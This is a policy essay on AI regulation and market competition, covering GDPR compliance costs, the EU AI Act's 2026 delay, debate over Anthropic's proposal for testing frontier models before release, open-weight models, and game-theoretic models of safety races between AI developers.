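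*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies were storing 26 percent less data and doing 15 percent less computing than similar American ones. The economists estimate that the law made data 20 percent more expensive to use, and that the increase was smaller for larger firms.

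The 20 percent figure, which became popular with critics of European regulation, overstates the burden on a typical business. Data accounts for about 19 percent of what a company spends on data and computing, so a 20 percent increase in the cost of data raises that spending by slightly less than 4 percent. Most companies spend far more on other things, such as wages, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that total production costs rose by between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. An AI developer spends a much larger part of its budget on data and computing, so the law would probably raise its costs more.

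Garrett Johnson, who led the study of website vendors, also surveyed this literature and concluded that it has "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms", as quoted in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*. The evidence supports the view that the GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones. There is weaker evidence that markets stayed more concentrated, because the clearest increase in concentration had mostly disappeared within seven months.

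### Fixed costs and exemptions

Compliance usually has a fixed part and a variable part. Under the GDPR, a company that must appoint a data protection officer needs one whether it has a thousand customers or a million, while the cost of answering customers' requests grows with their number. If *F* is the fixed cost, *v* is the variable cost per euro of revenue and *R* is revenue, then

*compliance cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v.*

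Suppose a rule costs every company €200,000 a year plus 0.5 percent of its revenue. As a company grows, the fixed €200,000 becomes a smaller share of its revenue, while the other part stays at 0.5 percent. The last column of the table shows what changes if the law exempts companies with revenue below €10 million.

| Annual revenue | Annual cost | Share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
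| €2 million | €210,000 | 10.5% | 0% |
| €20 million | €300,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| €2 billion | €10.2 million | 0.51% | 0.51% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company would need a healthy profit margin to survive the rule. Legislators can write such an exemption into almost any law, so a strict rule doesn't have to favor large firms over startups. American state laws on frontier models, for example, use revenue thresholds for this purpose.

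Exemptions create a different problem for growing companies. In this example, a company that increased its revenue from €9.9 million to €10.1 million would owe about €250,000 in new compliance costs, more than the €200,000 it gained, so it would do better to stay small. The €20 million company, which may be the most realistic challenger to the giant, gets no help and still pays three times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. A legislator can reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

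An exemption also won't help a small supplier whose customers fear liability. The website owners who dropped small vendors in 2018 were worried about their own fines. If the GDPR had exempted those vendors, the owners would have had even less assurance that the vendors were handling data properly. A hospital buying diagnostic software might avoid an exempt AI startup for the same reason.

### What the EU postponed

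The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets stricter rules for riskier systems. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or controls a safety function in a machine. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

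The rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Council approved it on June 29, less than five weeks before the old deadline.

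| Rule | Original date | Date under the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| National sandboxes for supervised testing | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
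| Ban on AI for sexual images of real people without consent, and of child abuse | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect three days ago, which was also the deadline for marking content. The Commission had proposed postponing that deadline for longer, but legislators shortened the delay.

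Developers of general-purpose models got no such relief. They must document their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that could pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, far more than California can.

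The postponement therefore temporarily deregulates how businesses use AI. The EU left the rules for the most powerful models almost unchanged.

### Why the EU waited

The official reason for the delay was that companies had no practical way to comply. The Act states general requirements but leaves the details to technical standards, which the European standards bodies were late in writing. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the law. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing companies, told Euronews (2025) that without those authorities the EU could not approve the companies that are supposed to check high-risk systems.

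This explanation is good, and the Commission's original proposal fits it closely. Under that proposal, the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and by the two final dates at the latest (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service). The experience with investors under GDPR also suggests that enforcing vague rules before anyone has explained them does unnecessary harm.

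The amendment came from a broader worry about European competitiveness as well as from missing standards. That worry led the EU to exempt machinery from the direct application of the Act and to give more companies simplified paperwork, changes that late standards didn't require. In a September 2024 report to the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, argued that accumulated regulation raises costs and keeps companies out of markets. He also blamed expensive energy and a shortage of investment. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules and cited the finding that the GDPR had made data 20 percent more expensive.

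The AI Act was one target of a general campaign to simplify EU rules. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the Commission proposed ten simplification packages, on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service. The two members of Parliament who steered the AI Act amendment gave different reasons for it. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, spoke of reducing red tape so that technology companies would stay in Europe, while Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, emphasized legal certainty and the new ban.

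In July 2025 more than forty European businesses, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay four months later. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay urgent but wanted legislators to reconsider the Act more thoroughly. The digital rights network EDRi opposed the amendment and warned in *AI Omnibus deal* that EU rules could remain open to pressure whenever safeguards became inconvenient.

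The US government also wanted looser rules. After Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, President Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November, days after the Commission's proposal, his commerce secretary linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in European digital regulation. This pressure may have made a delay more attractive, but it was probably not the main cause. If the EU had mainly wanted to please the US government, it would have weakened the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. Instead, it postponed rules that many European manufacturers, banks and employers disliked.

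### Who gained time

The AI Act's postponement gave companies that sell hiring software sixteen more months to comply, and makers of medical devices another year. Large American suppliers of business software benefit along with European ones. Job applicants and borrowers are among those who must wait longer for the Act's protections, though existing privacy and discrimination laws still cover them. Companies that prepared early lose some of the advantage they paid for.

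The Commission estimated that its original proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to Niestadt. More than half of that would come from ending companies' duty to train their staff about AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from the new timetable. Extending small companies' privileges to somewhat larger ones would save €2.5 million. These figures are rough because the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. But the total is only about 1 percent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, so the savings, though welcome to the companies that receive them, won't produce a European rival to OpenAI.

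The final law sets fixed dates for the rules to apply, a late change that small companies have particular reason to dislike. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to wait until standards and official guidance were available. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest American technology companies, asked for fixed dates. If the standards are late again, a company with a big legal department can work out its own way to comply by December 2027, but a ten-person company may have to guess how to comply.

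The amendment also has the Commission's AI Office supervise most systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. Google would answer mainly to one regulator for an assistant built on its own model, while a startup building a similar product on another company's model would deal with national authorities. A single regulator is convenient, but the AI Office may be stricter and more expert than most national regulators.

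The European Digital SME Alliance, another small-business group, supported the package but warned that "simplification alone will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies". It wants governments to favor European suppliers when they buy technology. That would address concentration more directly than a delay, but public services could end up paying more for worse products.

### Do European rules still spread?

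The EU's decisions affect competition elsewhere through the Brussels effect, Anu Bradford's 2012 term for the way EU rules spread abroad. A company may follow an EU rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. Other governments may copy the rule, sometimes because their own companies already comply with it.

The GDPR influenced both website practices and legislation outside the EU. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* found that websites serving people outside the EU also cut their connections to vendors, though the law did not require it. Johnson and colleagues describe the GDPR as a model for privacy laws in Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states. If the GDPR increased market concentration, that effect may also have spread beyond the EU.

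The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models should spread beyond Europe more easily than its high-risk rules, just as a state's rules on training models have more effect outside its borders than its rules on hiring software. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were less likely to spread anyway. Developers can also avoid European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld a model that could process images and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

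South Korea is a useful test of whether competition now pulls governments away from European-style rules, because it has copied European digital law before and wants to be among the world's top three AI powers. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, resembles the EU's AI Act in placing extra duties on "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and in requiring labels on AI-generated content.

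The Korean law took effect on schedule in January 2026, so South Korea's version of the high-risk rules started to apply almost two years before the EU's will. That is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. For the safety duties on powerful models, South Korea chose California's threshold over the EU's lower one.

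Japan regulated even more lightly, passing an AI law in 2025 with no penalties for companies. Colorado's 2024 law also resembled the EU's high-risk rules, but the state replaced it before it took effect. Governments are still borrowing European categories, but competition seems to be weakening the penalties attached to them. A $20,000 fine is too small to affect when a large developer releases a product.

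## The proposal to test frontier models before release, and the charge that it protects incumbents

In June 2026, the month the EU approved its delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules, Anthropic asked the US government to regulate frontier developers more strictly. Amodei made the case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic (2026) published the details in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. Critics suspected that Anthropic, a leading developer, was asking for rules that would keep competitors out.

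Amodei previously supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have required useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks this changed when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how seriously a frontier model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He now wants the government to treat AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft, with technical tests and the power to block a model that fails.

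### What Anthropic proposed

The framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei's essay mentions only the compute threshold, but the financial test matters more to the dispute about competition.

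Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results when they release a significantly more capable model, and publish an overall risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted reports, examine each developer's most capable models and publish its own review, including any disagreements. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, test those defenses regularly and report serious incidents within fifteen days.

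Anthropic left open how the government should block a model. Under its main option, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required test or report, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. It could also act if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

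This is weaker than the FAA comparison suggests. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before airlines can carry passengers in a new design, whereas an AI developer could release a model unless the agency found one of these violations. The outside evaluation would also happen at regular intervals, not necessarily before each release.

Congress has both weaker and stronger options. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to frontier models without requiring developers to get its approval, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need permission for each release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

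### The capture charge

Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, makes the charge most fully in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Miller compares Anthropic to a maker of brand-name drugs that designs the approval process for generics and makes it so expensive that no generic reaches the market. A ten-person startup can't hire people to understand and follow complicated rules, as a large company can. Miller quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

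Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies, as the evidence from Europe's privacy law showed. If testing, security and reporting cost every covered developer $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 0.03 percent for Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion a year in August, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). Some of that money would probably do little to improve safety. Amodei himself writes that when Anthropic sets rigid safety requirements for its future models, the least important requirements are likely to take up 95 percent of the effort.

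Anthropic would also have to change less than its competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that when Amodei repeated his request in a November 30 letter, he pointed out that the company already follows some of the proposals voluntarily. A law would make other companies pay for work that Anthropic already does. That would help Anthropic, but it would also be fair if the work is necessary and other companies save money by skipping it.

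A subtler form of capture comes from a regulator's reliance on the companies' expertise. Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build them, so a new regulator would have to borrow those companies' methods and often hire their staff. Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in a proposal OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. OpenAI's proposal described how federal law should override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure the risks or who would assess them.

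The suspicion crosses party lines. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing extremely fast, the company needs the industry to remain an "effective oligopoly". *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning New Republic, supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked for mandatory testing, including evaluations that a model must pass before release.

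### Amodei's reply

In an August 2026 reply to the investor Gavin Baker on the social network X, Amodei called it "a false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely. He argued that fair institutions can disperse power because they decide by rules instead of by who is strongest. He compared them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

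He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute. A safety rule can counter that concentration if it slows the largest developers and exempts the rest, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for models that are catching up.

The exemptions are the best part of this reply because anyone can check them. Miller's ten-person startup would be free of every duty in Anthropic's framework unless it earned $500 million or spent $1 billion on research. This protection comes almost entirely from the financial test, because a training run of 10²⁵ calculations costs only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a well-funded startup could afford.

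The reply is less convincing about a company trying to join the leaders. A challenger must spend far more than $1 billion on research to compete with OpenAI, so it would take on the full set of duties, probably while it was still losing money. Complying would take a small part of its budget, but a failed test or a slow evaluation could delay its first important product.

The comparison with courts also depends on conditions that don't yet exist for AI testing. People trust courts partly because judges are independent, the rules are public and the losing side can appeal. Even with these safeguards, rich litigants hire better lawyers. A new AI regulator would have to earn the same trust while relying on a handful of evaluators, some of whom might hope to work for the companies they examine.

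Amodei has separately defended Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of steps that cost the company money, including strict filters against biological misuse and support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. This is decent evidence that Anthropic wants more than rules that favor it, but a company with good motives can still propose a rule that entrenches its own position.

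### The dispute over open-weight models

The argument sharpened in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organized an open letter against restrictions on such models. Google and OpenAI signed it after some hesitation, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warned that extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture.

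In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American developers from competition but do nothing about terrorists or hackers, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants the same mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weights models good.

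Applying the same test to every model can favor closed models over open-weight ones. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, safeguards count in the risk assessment, so a closed model could pass while an equally capable open one fails. If the danger is real, a good test should produce that result, but it would still remove a cheap competitor to Anthropic's products.

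Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The open letter claimed that it helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite may be true in biology, where an attacker might turn common materials into a dangerous virus while governments need years to protect everyone against it. His argument is strong for biology but weaker for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Losing access to Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research", Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios.

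American law also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he hopes China would cooperate out of fear of biological weapons. Until it does, a strict test could keep American open-weight models off the market while people could still download Chinese ones.

The government's voluntary review had the opposite bias last summer. The Japanese technology site クラウド Watch reported in August that the review left out open-weight models (*オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き*, 2026). A developer could therefore avoid the review by releasing its model with open weights, the form that is hardest to withdraw.

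### How much competition the frontier needs

Critics who make the capture charge assume that protecting the leading developers from competition would be harmful. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a modest amount of market power could be useful. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, but their essay is about prices and innovation, not safety tests.

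They respond to legal scholars who fear that AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two companies would produce *Q₁* and *Q₂*, the condition is

*C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).*

High development costs and a low cost per customer can produce this result, as with railroads. Goldstein and Salib answer that development costs are small compared with the market. In their example, a developer spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running the model, and takes in more than $10 billion. They also doubt that the company with the most users will pull ahead by collecting the most data. Developers now improve models largely by having them practice in virtual environments that engineers build, which depends more on skill than on having many customers.

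Their best argument is that followers can match a leader's model for much less money. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million, though this figure leaves out its earlier research. A leader can therefore charge high prices only for what cheaper models can't yet do.

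Goldstein and Salib compare this temporary advantage to a patent, which lets an inventor charge more for a while to make inventing worthwhile. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on innovation and growth. If the government capped prices or broke up the leaders too early, companies might spend less on improving their models, and customers could eventually pay more for worse products.

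The essay is convincing about prices, which fell eightfold in about eight months between OpenAI's o3 model and its more capable successor, GPT-5. It is less reassuring about power, because Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where concentration is greatest. A training cost of $1 billion also looks small compared with what the leading companies now spend on compute. And a company could sell cheaply to the public and still have worrying influence over the government.

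Frazier wants many more companies developing frontier models. He compares AI with the American car industry under Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, when customers had few choices and the cars looked alike. A small group of companies can also more easily reach an understanding with officials, so concentration can cause regulatory capture as well as result from it. Frazier expects competition to improve safety too, because a business choosing between two equally capable models will probably buy the safer one.

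Competition encourages developers to fix defects that hurt the buyer. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its customers' data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that can't help a stranger make a virus. Competition therefore gives developers little incentive to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, which is the kind of harm Anthropic's tests are meant to catch.

Frazier disagrees with Goldstein and Salib about how many leaders the industry needs, but in both accounts customers benefit when other companies can catch up. A testing rule affects how long that takes:

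*months without a comparable rival = follower's lag + follower's testing delay − leader's testing delay.*

Suppose the follower is six months behind and testing takes two months. The leader has six months alone on the market if both companies must test, and four if only the leader must. But if the follower has an open-weight model that can never pass, the leader's advantage lasts until someone builds a closed model that does. A follower that copies the leader's released model would gain less from an exemption, since it has to wait for that release.

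### What makes a safety rule favor incumbents

A safety rule entrenches incumbents if it burdens challengers more heavily or lets incumbents influence who may compete. The burden depends on the threshold at which the rule applies and the fixed cost of complying. Incumbents' influence depends on who does the testing, how much discretion officials have and whether a company can appeal. The rule's treatment of open-weight models can affect both the burden and the influence.

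Anthropic's threshold favors small companies, but it may not last. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model keeps halving every eight months, then in two years a run of 10²⁵ calculations could produce a model that would take eight times as many today. Small companies could then build dangerous models without facing any tests. Anthropic suggests that the government may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do. The tests would then cover these models, but they would also apply to some of the startups whose exemption is Amodei's best answer to the charge that the proposal protects incumbents.

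Fixed costs would do little harm to the companies now covered, though they would still favor the largest. Anthropic proposes fines that rise with revenue, which helps, and suggests that the government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators. The framework doesn't require companies to contribute to that fund in proportion to their revenue, but if they did, much of the advantage of size would disappear.

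The choice of evaluators is a bigger problem. The June framework warned that developers would look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random. Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress that left out most of these protections. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the version that leaked in October.

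| | June framework | Leaked draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Suggests licenses or official ratings | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | Suggests public or pooled funding | Developers may pay, if the amount doesn't depend on the results |
| Who can block a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
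| Grounds for blocking | Missing or inadequate tests, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law overrides them only if it is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides them |

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators under the draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". That would be a different kind of capture from the one Miller fears, because it would make the rule easy on the companies it covers instead of hard on their rivals. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The problem already exists without a law, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have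 agreed with the White House to hire their own outside auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Anthropic's framework does better at limiting discretion. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Both limits make it harder for an official to favor a friendly company. The present arrangement is worse. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secret criteria give a company with good contacts in the administration an advantage over a newcomer.

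The framework also lets a developer challenge a decision quickly in court. This matters most to a small competitor, which might not survive a long wait. The leaked draft went further by requiring the court to decide without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse but must remain usable, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz thinks the government should block a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. The June framework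 allowed a version of this for imminent catastrophes, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic's proposal is most likely to protect Anthropic against competition from open-weight models. The company sells only closed models, and its framework gives credit for safeguards that an open-weight developer can't guarantee after release. The government could limit this effect by setting a separate threshold for each danger and publishing it in advance, so that an open model with no dangerous knowledge of biology would not fail because of a general suspicion of open weights. Amodei also points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. If those methods work, a developer could release an open model that passes the same test as a closed one, and Anthropic would have to compete with it.

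## Why competing companies cut back on safety, and the lawsuit over slowing down

A mandatory test slows every frontier developer it covers. Without one, each company decides how much time and compute to spend on safety, knowing that its rivals may spend less. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down together. Within a week, four chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic and three competitors, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement.

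### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c*, its skill at building AI, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

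The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds somebody else winning. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, since a laboratory knows its budget and staff but may not know how hard the remaining problems are. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, which costs it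 *ε/n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(n × e),*

up to a maximum of 1. The next table gives the result for *μ* = 1. Because all teams choose the same level, it is also the chance that the race ends safely.

| Number of teams | Safety when enmity is 1 | Safety when enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With five hostile teams, the race ends in disaster four times out of five. Each team has a 4 percent chance of winning safely, and would have a 20 percent chance if all five took full precautions. They cut back on precautions anyway, because the only team taking full precautions would hardly ever win.

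A larger *μ* makes the race safer, because skill then decides more of the outcome and a team gains less by taking risks. Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies, so the model is useful for the direction of these effects but not for the percentages.

### A rule that binds one side

The model can also test the fear that a country or company will lose if it accepts a safety rule alone. Take two teams with *μ* = *e* = 1 and make one of them keep its safety at 0.8. The other team knows about the rule and can do as it likes. If it chooses safety *a*, below 0.8, it wins with probability *1 − (0.2 + a)²/2*. It wants to win safely, so it maximizes

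*a × [1 − (0.2 + a)²/2],*

which gives *a* ≈ 0.69.

| | No rule | One team held to 0.8 | Both held to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the free team | 0.5 | 0.69 | – |
| Free team's chance of winning | 50% | 61% | – |
| Chance that the race ends safely | 50% | 73% | 80% |

When a rule applies to only one team, the other team also becomes more careful. It wins more often because its rival is held back, so cutting precautions would endanger more wins that it would have had anyway. Regulating one team achieves about three quarters of the improvement that regulating both would.

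Regulating only one team raises its chance of winning safely from 25 to 31 percent, so the team is better off even if it regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe. Opponents of one-sided regulation are right that the regulated team wins less often, 39 percent of the time instead of 50.

This depends heavily on the free team's response. If it stayed at 0.5, it would win about 76 percent of the races, and the regulated team's chance of winning safely would fall to about 20 percent. The race would still end safely 57 percent of the time, slightly more often than with no rule. A government considering regulating alone therefore has to judge whether its rival would use its advantage to be careful or to get further ahead.

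The rule must also be binding. Once the free team has settled on a safety level of 0.69, the regulated team could raise its chance of winning safely from 31 to 35 percent by lowering its own to about 0.61. If the rule were only a voluntary promise, the regulated team would have an incentive to break it, and the free team would then cut back on safety as well.

The outcome is more lopsided if risk-taking matters more than skill. With *μ* = 0.5, two unregulated teams each choose a safety level of 0.25. Holding one team to 0.8 raises the chance of a safe outcome from 25 to about 66 percent, but it also makes the unregulated team much more likely to win, which it then does 79 percent of the time.

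The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, that there is only one race, with one prize, and that each team properly weighs the risk of disaster when choosing its level of safety. A company would choose less safety than the formula predicts if it underestimated the danger, or if its investors would lose only money in a disaster that killed other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies also have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed or hard to trace.

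### Safety through fewer competitors

In the formula, safety falls as the number of teams rises. A single team with *μ* = 1 has no competitors, so it takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

That advice conflicts with the aim of dispersing power. The model ends when somebody builds the AI, so it doesn't cover what the winner does next. A merged laboratory with complete technical safety could still use its AI to impose its will on everyone else. Breaking it into five competitors would reduce that danger, but in the model it would also lower safety from 1 to 0.2.

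Reducing enmity is one way to avoid part of this choice. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes two teams choose full safety, just as merging them would. A team has less reason to fear a rival's victory if courts, elections and competition law will still restrain the winner. The race may therefore be safer if teams expect such checks than if they believe the winner will rule the world. Companies could also lower the stakes by promising to give away a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include such a promise.

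Even in the original model, adding competitors doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take big risks. When skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win.

However, knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and *μ* = *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when nobody knows any capability, and 67 percent when each team knows only its own or everyone knows everything. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins and takes only the precautions its lead allows, so its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

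### What later models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Like the older model, it finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts the pool toward speed and raises the risk. But it also finds a critical market size above which companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, though whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Consolidation improves welfare only under some conditions, so the paper does not support mergers in general.

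Competition can even make companies release products too late. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), a company may hold back so that a rival releases its product first and discovers the problems. Releasing too early becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike. Leading laboratories use similar methods and copy one another quickly, so releasing too early is probably the greater danger for them. A bank or hospital deciding when to use a model seems more likely to wait.

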